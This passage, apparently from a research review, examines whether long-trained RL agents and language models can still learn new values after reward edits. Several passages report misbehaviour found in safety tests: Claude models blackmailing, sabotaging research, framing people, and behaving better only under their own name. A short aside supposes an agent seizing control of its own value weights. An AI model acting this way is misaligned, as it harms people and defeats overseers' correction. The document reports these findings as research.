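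Anand and Precup's own method splits the value estimate in two:

V(s) = V_P(s) + V_T(s)

The transient part, V_T, learns quickly from the temporal-difference error during a task. When the task ends, the permanent part, V_P, takes small steps toward the combined estimate, and V_T resets to zero. If values are kept in a table and tasks are drawn at random, V_P provably settles at the average of all the tasks' value functions. A goal worth +1 half the time and −1 the other half has an average value of 0, so after a swap, the estimate for the goal that has just become bad starts near 0 instead of near +1. With the robot's step size of 0.1, it turns negative at the first update instead of the seventh. The method needed far less experience after a swap than either version of Q-learning.

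That advantage came from repeated swaps. If an agent has trained under only one reward, and V_P has fully learned the old values, another of Anand and Precup's theorems implies that the combined estimate changes exactly as it would under ordinary temporal-difference learning with the same data and step sizes. So the method may give no advantage the first time the reward is changed. Engineers could vary the reward during training to prepare the agent for later changes, but the agent's behaviour would vary too.

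A longer experiment is more relevant to the concern about old agents. An agent roamed an endless grid for 2.1 million steps, collecting coloured items. The rewards for the items changed every 150,000 steps, without any signal to the agent. A standard DQN agent collected less and less reward as the run went on, and a large replay buffer made this worse because the stored experience was out of date. The decline resembles loss of plasticity, but the terrain also differed from place to place, and Anand and Precup attribute the decline to the conflicting values that the network had to learn. The fall in reward is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

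### Changing the weights on separate drives

In Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI, the reward combines several innate drives, and the agent can learn a separate value estimate for each. The programmers write a simple formula, perhaps a weighted average, that combines these estimates into one score for a plan. If they change the formula, the agent's preferences change immediately. Byrnes calls this real-time steering, and contrasts it with model-free agents that play Atari games, whose behaviour changes only gradually after programmers change the reward.

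Suppose an agent is choosing between two plans. Plan A scores 5 on curiosity and 1 on altruism, and plan B scores 1 and 4. At first the agent gives curiosity a weight of 0.9 and altruism a weight of 0.1:

A: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

B: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

The engineers then swap the two weights:

A: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

B: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7

The agent now prefers plan B without having learned anything new. If the two weights always add up to 1, the preference switches when the weight on curiosity falls below 3/7, or about 0.43. Since the value networks don't change, changing the weights would work even if the networks had lost all their plasticity.

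Byrnes compares the effect to nausea, which can make even the thought of cake slightly unpleasant before the person has eaten any. Byrnes expects this kind of control to be as important for safety as a car's steering wheel, while admitting to not knowing exactly how to use it. (A capable agent might also try to take control of the weights itself.)

The change is immediate only if the agent uses the combined score to choose actions. In an actor-critic agent, new weights would change the policy's training signal, but the policy would still need plasticity to learn from it.

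Successor features apply the same idea to more detailed parts of the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of what happens, r = φ · w. Here φ is a list of quantities that the reward depends on, such as parcels delivered and parcels dropped, and w holds the weight on each. The value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is the expected discounted sum of future rewards. Because w is the same at every step, it can be taken outside the sum:

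Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ · w ] = E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent learns ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature. If the engineers change the weights w, the agent multiplies the same ψ by the new w to get its new values.

Suppose the parcel robot has learned one policy that drops parcels and another that lowers them gently. Over a given period, ignoring discounting, the first policy delivers six parcels and drops all six, so ψ = (6, 6). The second is slower and delivers four, dropping none, so ψ = (4, 0). With the original reward, w = (1, 0), dropping is worth 6 and lowering is worth 4. To make each dropped parcel score −1 overall, the engineers set w to (1, −2). Dropping is now worth 6 − 12 = −6 and lowering is still worth 4, so the robot switches to lowering without breaking another parcel.

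*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and explains that an agent can also combine its learned policies into one that is at least as good as each of them under the new reward. The agent scores every action under every policy and takes the action with the highest score.

Both schemes depend on what the agent learned to estimate before the edit. If none of the robot's features records whether a parcel is fragile, no choice of w can penalize dropping only the fragile ones. Meinert and colleagues point out that the guarantees for successor features assume a shared set of features can express all future rewards. In the original experiments, Barreto and colleagues either supplied the features or had the agent learn them from earlier rewarded tasks.

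Engineers can add a new value estimate for a new reward term. Meinert and colleagues' method, CORe3, does this whenever a new objective appears. It also learns to predict the rewards for earlier objectives, so the agent can keep training toward them after the real rewards stop. But the new estimate starts untrained and uses layers that the older estimates share. If those layers have lost plasticity or merged the features it needs, the new estimate may train slowly.

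Sharing layers can also damage estimates that are not in use. Anand and Precup gave a DQN agent a separate output layer for each task and the identity of the current task, but it still did worse than their own method. They think the shared layers kept changing while the unused outputs did not, so the two no longer matched. Engineers who want to raise the weight on altruism later should therefore keep training its estimate, even while its weight is close to zero.

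Another limit is that the estimates are based on the agent's old behaviour. Suppose plan C leads to a room where someone needs help. An altruistic agent would stay and score 10 on altruism, but the old agent always wandered off to explore, so its estimates for C are 2 for curiosity and 0.5 for altruism. Under the new weights, C scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, far behind plan B at 3.7. The agent won't choose C, the best plan, until it learns what its new behaviour would achieve there. Some methods reduce this problem by training one policy for many weightings in advance, but then the engineers have to include the weighting they will later want.

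### Planning after a local change in reward

A planner need not have learned in advance what its new behaviour would achieve, because it can work this out. With a model stored in a table, it repeats the following update for every state:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here p̂ is the world-model's prediction of the next state, and r̂ is a learned prediction of the reward. If r̂ changes at one state, repeated updates spread the effect to every state from which the agent might reach it, including states the agent has not visited since the change.

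Animals can do something similar. Meinert and colleagues recount experiments in which rats explored a maze without food. When food appeared, they soon ran the maze almost as well as rats that had received food from the start.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test of whether artificial agents have this ability, called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. An agent first learns a task with two goals, worth 4 and 2. The experimenters then reduce the first goal's reward from 4 to 1 and confine the agent to a small zone around it. The agent can learn about the new reward there, but gets no new experience of anywhere else. Finally, they let it start elsewhere again and measure how much more training it needs before it heads for the second goal.

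Although the reward changes in only one place, the best action changes almost everywhere. For example, in a state 10 steps from the first goal and 15 from the second, with a discount factor of 0.97 per step, the first goal is originally worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 2.95, and the second is worth 2 × 0.97¹⁵, or about 1.27. After the change, the first is worth about 0.74, so the agent should head for the second instead.

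The score, called LoCA regret, adds up the training steps in the last phase, weighting each by the share of test runs that still fail to reach the better goal in time. A score of zero means the agent reached the better goal in time from the start of that phase. The experimenters also measured LoCA regret for new agents trained from scratch on the changed task. The figures below are in thousands of steps, averaged over 10 runs on a 25-by-4 grid. The multi-step models learned with a smaller step size than the other planners.

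| Agent | New agent | After training on the old reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa, no model | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Planner that updates every state | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Planner that updates only the current state | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Planner with a one-step model | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Planner with a two-step model | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Planner with a five-step model | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The planner that updated every state needed no retraining, even when it learned its model with a step size ten times smaller. The model-free agents needed a lot of retraining, though only about half as much training as new agents. That difference depends partly on how the experimenters initialised the new agents. Still, in this tabular setting, training under the old reward helped more than it hurt.

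The results for multi-step models are more worrying for engineers who hope to keep an agent's world-model and replace its values. The five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps after taking an action. It learned while the agent was heading for the first goal, so it predicts that the agent will keep heading there. These predictions helped a new agent learn, but an agent already trained on the old reward gained nothing from that training. A world-model can therefore retain some of the agent's old values even if nobody designed it to.

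van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They made the top of the hill the first goal and stopping at the bottom the second. With its best settings, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free Sarsa. So planning helped, but MuZero still fell short of the table-based planner's zero on the grid. The experimenters also tried PlaNet, a planner that learns its model from images, but it could not solve Mountain Car at all.

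### Why deep planners failed

A simpler version of the test checks only whether an agent comes close to the best possible score after the reward changes. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) applied it to PlaNet and to DreamerV2, which trains its policy on experience generated by its world-model. The agents controlled a two-jointed arm and could earn reward by holding its tip on either of two targets. Both agents mastered the original task but failed to adapt when most of the reward for the better target was removed.

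Wan and colleagues ran each agent in two ways. In the first, the agent kept all its old experience in the replay buffer. DreamerV2 then predicted too high a reward for the changed target because it was still training on the old rewards. In the second, they emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. DreamerV2 then predicted the right reward for the changed target but the wrong rewards everywhere else, because it had no data from outside the zone to train on and forgot what it had learned there.

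The network failed because of the old data in one case and catastrophic forgetting in the other. This was not loss of plasticity in the usual sense, since the network learned the new reward once the old data had gone. A planner with a simpler, linear model adapted well on Mountain Car, partly because learning about one state affected its predictions for only a few others. When Wan and colleagues replaced the linear model with a neural network, the planner no longer adapted. Even with the best settings they found, it gradually forgot the second goal.

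In the last phase of the test, the agents could again start anywhere and receive the new rewards. This is closer to a real edit, because the engineers' robot would not normally be confined to one corner of the warehouse. PlaNet and DreamerV2 still performed poorly if they had kept their old replay buffers.

An edit that changes only some of an agent's values can also leave it worse off than one that changes none. In a grid version of the test, Sarsa kept going to the first goal and collected its reduced reward of 1. Two planners also failed to adapt, but each planner's values had become inconsistent, and they mostly moved back and forth between the goals, earning nothing. Engineers who saw the robot abandon its old habit might think the edit was working, even though the robot had stopped doing anything useful.

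The test is harder than the engineers' problem in one respect, because the engineers have the code for the new reward and the agents in the test do not. Van Seijen and colleagues mention PETS, a family of planners that use the true reward function instead of learning to predict it. They regard this as a limitation, but it would be an advantage after the reward is edited, because the planner could use the new reward for its next decision.

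### Removing old rewards without forgetting the rest

A partial solution is to delete old data only where new data has arrived. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, trained a network on the agent's early random movements to estimate how close two states are. Once the replay buffer holds enough samples from around a newly visited state, each new sample replaces the oldest one nearby. Old rewards near the changed goal soon disappear from the buffer, while experience of the rest of the environment stays.

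PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted with this buffer, as did a neural planner on Mountain Car, which used about 30,000 stored samples compared with 4.5 million in the ordinary buffer. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the changed target, whose true reward had dropped from 4 to 1. If it was averaging the old and new rewards, half the samples it learned from were old. The prediction would then fall below 2, the reward for the other target, only when more than two-thirds of the samples were new.

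In a small grid, two planners with large ordinary buffers adapted for a while, because they had received enough new rewards to correct what they had learned about the first goal and their buffers still held experience of the second. Their performance got worse again as that older experience dropped out. A test soon after the reward changed could therefore have passed an agent that later failed.

For PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from sequences of steps, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the old sequences but blanked out the outdated rewards, so the networks still learned from the recorded events but not from those rewards. The parcel robot's engineers could do the same if they lacked the force readings to recompute a reward, deleting the old score for a drop and keeping the record of how the parcel fell.

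The method has been tested only on easy tasks. The agents could explore everywhere by moving at random, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require better planning.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divided the reward model as well as the buffer. Its agent groups states with similar rewards and gives each group its own output layer for predicting reward. In these tests it always formed three groups, one for each goal and one for everywhere else. When a state gives an unexpected reward, the agent clears the old samples for that state's group, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that group's output layer. It adapted much faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer, including in versions with noisy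 rewards and slippery ground.

Freezing the rest of the model prevents forgetting, but the output layer can then use only the features the network already has. The experimenters always changed the reward for a whole goal at once, so they did not test an edit that needs new features, such as a penalty that applies only to fragile parcels.

### Keeping the world-model and replacing the values

In most of the reset experiments described earlier, agents relearned quickly because they kept a replay buffer. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that keeps only its world-model. They trained it with a method called DRAGO on a series of tasks with the same physics and different rewards. At the start of each new task, DRAGO discards the old experience and resets the reward model, the value function and the policy to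 random weights.

DRAGO has two ways to stop the world-model from forgetting. In the first, a generative network produces situations like those in earlier tasks, a frozen copy of the old world-model predicts their outcomes, and the current model is then trained on these examples. In the second, a separate policy earns reward for visiting states that the old model predicts well and the current one does not.

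The agent builds on TD-MPC, a planner that imagines many sequences of actions and scores each one over a fixed number of steps, H:

score = Σ γᵗ rₜ + γᴴ Q(s_H, a_H)

The sum covers the rewards it predicts for those steps, and the last term is a learned estimate of all reward after them. If engineers gave such a planner the new reward code but kept its old value function, it would evaluate the next H steps by the new reward and everything later by the old values. This is a good reason to reset the value function as well.

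Ordinary TD-MPC trains its world-model partly on errors in predicting reward and value, so the old reward influences which features the model learns. DRAGO prevents those errors from changing its world-model, which learns only to predict what happens. This makes it easier to keep the agent's knowledge without keeping its old values.

Sun and colleagues tested DRAGO on new tasks that combined parts of earlier ones. After 20 episodes, it scored higher than an agent trained from scratch on all eight of the cheetah and two-legged walker tasks. On one, in which a simulated cheetah starts in mid-jump and has to run backward, DRAGO scored 332 and the other agent scored 45.

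The comparison with an ordinary TD-MPC agent that carried its world-model from task to task is harder to interpret. In longer tests, this agent did consistently worse than a new agent trained from scratch, and Sun and colleagues suggest that it may have lost plasticity. After 20 episodes, however, it was ahead of the new agent on seven of the eight tasks. The old world-model may have helped at first and hindered learning later. Loss of plasticity could explain the later effect, but the agent had also forgotten much of its earlier knowledge, and the old rewards had shaped its features, so either of these could explain it too. Even DRAGO did worse than a new agent in one of the longer tests.

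DRAGO's results suggest that an agent's values can be replaced while its knowledge is kept, at least for simple simulated bodies and three or four training tasks. They don't show whether an existing value network can learn a new reward, because DRAGO discards that network. Plan2Explore, another method that Meinert and colleagues review, doesn't test this either, because it explores without any task reward and so has no earlier task values to overcome. It then uses its world-model to learn new tasks with little or no further experience.

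Other recent papers study changes to the physics instead of the reward, and some of their advice would be wrong for a reward edit. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors errors in its own predictions and discards old experience when they rise. A reward edit doesn't change the physics, so those errors wouldn't rise and the agent would keep experience labeled with the old rewards. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the usefulness of old experience depends on the size of the change and on how closely the data's age tracks how outdated it is. After a reward edit, only the reward labels in old experience are wrong, regardless of its age, so engineers would do better to correct or delete those labels than to discard the experience.

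### A missing experiment

None of these studies trains one agent for a very long time and then changes only its reward. The experiment with rotating item rewards lasted 2.1 million steps, the Mountain Car agents collected about 4.5 million samples, and the *Plasticine* sequence with the simulated dog lasted 4 million steps. The simulated ant, by comparison, trained for up to 50 million steps, and some Rainbow experiments covered 2 billion. Most of the studies of changed rewards therefore stopped before the damage from long training would be expected to appear.

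The recent studies of continual planners do not fill the gap either. Meinert and colleagues note that these studies use a limited number of tasks and restart the environment between episodes. They conclude that it is still unclear whether an agent that learns continually can update what it has learned about the things that changed and keep what is still true.

Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could save copies of an agent at several points in a very long run, then give each copy the same new reward. They would recompute the rewards in each copy's replay buffer, so that old labels could not cause a failure, and train a new network on the same data for comparison. If the copies that had trained longer learned the new values more slowly than the new network, the cause would be their networks. Researchers could try both reversing every reward and adding a penalty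 that depends on something the old reward ignored.

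## Evidence from large language models

Large language models are the largest neural networks that developers train for long periods, so researchers can use them to test whether loss of plasticity occurs in networks far larger than those that control simulated ants or play Atari games. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, and usually apply reinforcement learning as well.

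Large language models are an imperfect substitute for the parcel robot because their values don't come mainly from a hand-written reward function. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains the values of its Claude models using documents about a written constitution, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning environments. Pretraining also gives the model expectations about how an AI behaves, many of them probably from science fiction. The nearest equivalent to editing the robot's reward is therefore changing the examples or how developers score the model's answers.

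### When plasticity loss begins

The most direct test of plasticity in these models is an experiment by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who trained models on eight languages in rotation. The models came in eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the layer that converts tokens into numbers. They trained on each language for 5 billion tokens at a time, so one cycle took 40 billion, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or almost 2 trillion tokens. The researchers reset the optimiser at every change of language, so the results cannot be explained by the optimiser's out-of-date running averages, which can wreck a network when its targets change.

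At first, more training on the eight languages helped the models learn Vietnamese, the held-out test language. Compared with its score after the first cycle, the 53-million-parameter model improved by 0.5% and the largest by more than 1.5%. Later the trend reversed in every model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues took the best point on each model's smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss, and measured it in tasks, where one task is one visit to one language. They then fitted a formula that relates the onset T to the number of parameters P:

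T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula (tasks) | Tokens seen by the observed onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 | 310 billion |
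| 314 million | 118 | 138 | 590 billion |

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the onset by only about 77%. The onset came after about 6,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and about 1,900 in the largest.

For a model with one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 2.77 × 10⁷, which gives an onset of 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. For a model with seven billion parameters, the onset is about five times as late (7^0.8269 ≈ 5.0), at about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

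The second estimate is much less secure than the first. The fit rests on eight models, and the exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, so its 95% range is roughly 0.58 to 1.08. That range includes 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted a straight line, which matched the eight models almost as well. It was worse at predicting a model left out of the fit, with a typical error of 31 tasks, compared with 18 for the formula. The line gives 372 tasks for one billion parameters, almost the same as the formula, but about 2,500 tasks, or 12.6 trillion tokens, for seven billion. A seven-billion-parameter model is also 22 times the size of the largest one they trained.

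The effect is small. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues changed only the language that a model had seen just before the Vietnamese test, its score changed by up to 2%. These differences often hid the decline they were looking for, so they had to restrict the extra tests to languages with similar effects on Vietnamese. The onset is also only the point where the model's score begins to decline from its best, well before the model becomes a poor learner. The 27-million-parameter model began to decline after 80 billion tokens, but its score took 320 billion to become worse than it had been after the first cycle. If a mature value network lost plasticity at this rate, engineers could still change its values by editing its reward, but they would need somewhat more data.

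The decline also occurred when the data stayed constant. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. After 475 billion tokens, the 27-million-parameter model did worse than on its first test, compared with 320 billion under rotation. Constant data may therefore slow the loss, but the comparison is inexact because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other. The simulated ant also declined, far more severely, on a floor with constant friction.

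The measurements inside the networks did not identify a single cause. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, showed no rise in dormant units after the fifth cycle. The average size of the weights in the 106-million-parameter model fell for twelve cycles while its learning got worse. There were also changes in the attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it uses for each prediction. Some heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the whole text, and others concentrated it on very few tokens. Neither change was consistently associated with the loss of plasticity across models.

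The training schedule may have contributed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose the learning rates that worked best for 5 billion tokens of English, then used them for runs up to hundreds of times longer, with a short warm-up at the start of each language. Developers of large models usually lower the learning rate during training. Such a decline can affect how well a network learns, as the Atari experiments with Rainbow showed, so the formula may not hold for models trained on a different schedule.

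### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Larger models show a related problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before the copies were fine-tuned to follow instructions, those with more pretraining always did better. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Overall, it did only as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

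The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, fairly close to the 1.8 trillion the formula gives for a model of this size. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That result is consistent with an onset at 9 trillion, but equally with any other onset above 3 trillion, or with none. Meta has already pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 10 trillion at which the formula puts the onset for eight billion parameters.

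The copies of OLMo-1B also differed in their learning rates, because the developers had been lowering the rate during pretraining. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Extra pretraining therefore gave fine-tuning a better model to start from, but it also made the model lose more of its ability when its weights changed. Past a certain point, this loss outweighed the benefit of starting from a better model.

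They worked out why this can happen in a simple network with two layers and no activation functions, which has to learn a d-by-d table of numbers. It learns the features of this table one at a time, beginning with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the squared error by σ². But if someone later adds noise of standard deviation γ to every weight, that feature adds about 2dγ²σ to the error. Learning it is worthwhile only if:

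σ > 2dγ²

If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 reduces the error by 4 and adds 1 once there is noise, so the network still performs better with it. A feature of strength 0.4 reduces the error by 0.16 but adds 0.2 once there is noise, so learning it improves performance before the noise and worsens it afterwards. The network learns the weakest features last, so long pretraining eventually adds only features below the threshold.

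Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count these results as evidence of plasticity loss, and the fine-tuned models sometimes ended up worse at the new task. But much of the damage was to what the models already knew. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its performance on the new task but also made it forget more of its other abilities. A value network with this problem would adjust readily when engineers changed the reward, but the parcel robot might learn that dropping parcels is bad and become worse at driving.

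Engineers could protect the old abilities by fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate, though the model might then not learn the new task well enough. Springer and colleagues found that the result depends on how the best learning rate for the new task changes as pretraining gets longer. If that rate falls quickly, the model can keep its old abilities and still learn the new task. If it falls slowly, the old abilities suffer, and if it stays the same, performance on the new task suffers too. They left reinforcement learning for future work, so it remains to be tested whether changing the reward would do the same damage as changing the training examples.

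### When reasoning training stalls

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is one part of language model training that uses a simple reward function written in code. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, and the code gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Progress in this training often stalls early, in many cases because the model has stopped producing varied answers. Such a stall can look like loss of plasticity.

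Researchers measure this variety by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible next token. The entropy is about 0.69 when two tokens each have a 50% chance, and about 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With the standard method, the model's entropy soon collapsed, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose sharply, then levelled off. In another run, they added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level, and that model kept improving and overtook the first.

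The comparison suggests that the first model stalled because it had too little variety to learn from. It doesn't completely rule out lost plasticity, because Jin and colleagues used the bonus throughout training rather than adding it to a model that had already stalled. A more direct test would be to restore variety to the stalled model's answers and see whether it started to improve again. Low entropy is not always harmful, since the model's scores on a programming test tended to be higher when its entropy was lower.

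A model can also become more accurate on average while solving fewer problems. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They measured single-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 training steps the chance of success in 256 attempts fell below the original model's and kept falling.

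Suppose a model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 2%, for an average of 21%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of missing B every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in 0.01%. Its average rises to 45%, but its chance of solving B in 256 attempts falls to about 2.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, the model learns only from the answers it produces, so if it never solves B, it is never rewarded for the right solution. Second, each update for A also changes the probabilities of answers to other problems, often making correct ones less likely. This resembles churn, the side effects of updates described earlier. These effects grew during training, and Nguyen and colleagues cite work that connects such growth to plasticity loss, so this problem and plasticity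 loss may overlap. But when they concentrated training on problems the model rarely solved, and added a term to preserve what it could already do, its score for many attempts rose throughout training, so the network could still learn the solutions if it received a useful signal about them.

An edited reward would have the same difficulty if it favoured behaviour that the model almost never produces. Suppose engineers began to reward a language model for admitting mistakes, which it did in only one of every 10,000 answers. In training on 16 answers to each of 100 questions, the chance of even one admission would be about 15%. Developers of language models can write examples of the behaviour and fine-tune the model on them before using the new reward, a remedy that the parcel robot's engineers may lack.

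### Whether trained-in behaviour lasts

Experiments on language models have also tested whether behaviour survives further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that when fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour, later fine-tuning tends to bring it back towards what the model learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. In their theory, behaviour learned from more data is like a stiffer spring, which changes less under the same force. Pretraining uses far more data than the stages that follow it, so behaviour learned in those later stages is the first to change.

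The theory treats training as data compression and assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption still needs checking. Their experiments support the theory more directly. They saved models at several stages of fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the answers of the next or of an earlier one. Moving back towards the pretrained model gave a lower training error than moving away from it, with every model and dataset they tried.

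They also found that a behaviour faded faster at first in models that had received more training in it. One test used a harmless behaviour, writing positive film reviews. Ordinary error correction could explain part of this, since an estimate further from its target moves further at each update. But it can't explain why the models with more training ended up showing less of the behaviour than the others, because correction at a fixed rate would never take the higher of two estimates below the lower one.

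The comparison most relevant to an old agent is between models with different amounts of pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested copies of a small open model after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and found that the trained-in behaviour faded faster at first in the copies with more pretraining. It also faded faster in larger models. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks simply become rigid with age. They are consistent with the greater sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found, since a model that changes more with every update would also lose recently learned behaviour faster.

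If elasticity is a general property of these models, engineers can easily remove a value learned in a short, late stage of training, but they may have trouble making its replacement last. A value learned in pretraining would be harder to change, because the model would tend to return to it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account to look for ways to preserve safety training through later updates.

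Elasticity may matter less for an agent like the parcel robot, whose values came from reinforcement learning throughout its life. It has no behavior from earlier training on different data to revert to. But if its engineers trained it for years under one reward and then briefly under another, the first reward would account for far more of its training data, as pretraining does in a language model. Ji and colleagues did not test that case.

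### Learning the new behaviour too narrowly

A model that cannot learn a new value will keep failing even on the cases it is trained on. Another model may learn those cases perfectly but behave as before everywhere else. Restoring plasticity would not help the second model, because it has already learned everything its training examples required.

Kutasov and colleagues encountered this problem with older Claude models. They tested the models in fictional situations where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data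 it fell to about 1%.

By that measure, the model had learned the new behaviour. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such examples, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those examples. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this kind of training is risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

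Training on quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. The model was never in the dilemma and had no tools to act with. About 3 million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the near-copies had, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the reasoning was essential. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

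The same model, with the same earlier training, learned narrowly from one set of examples and broadly from another. Its plasticity was identical at the start, so the examples caused the difference. Penalizing the parcel robot for every drop in one warehouse might teach it to lower parcels only in that warehouse, and engineers who tested it there would wrongly conclude that its values had changed.

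Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour arose because safety training had consisted mostly of chats and did not cover situations where the model could act. In those situations, they think, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its better behaviour depended partly on the name.

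They then tried to change those expectations directly by training a model that had only been pretrained on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, followed by ordinary chat examples. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. This is evidence that values can survive a further stage of training, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour and so favoured the same values. Changing the reward to contradict the earlier values would be a much harder test. Because these experiments added the documents before the model's usual training in values, they also don't show that the documents would work as well on a finished model.

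Earlier training can affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values if the documents had described different specifications. By analogy, two robots given the same penalty might learn different lessons, one to protect parcels and the other to avoid whatever the engineers measure. If the engineers looked only at the new reward and the robots' behaviour in training, they could not tell which lesson each robot had learned.

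Other results on short retraining are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to search for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and excessive flattery. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods greatly reduced the behaviour while largely preserving the model's general abilities, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used and to conversations designed to expose bad behaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

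The models must have been able to learn for half an hour of training to achieve this. But the agents tried many methods and kept the best, and public benchmarks already existed for every failure they worked on. Engineers trying to change a value that no benchmark measures would have no comparable way to choose between methods, and might settle for one that works only on their examples.

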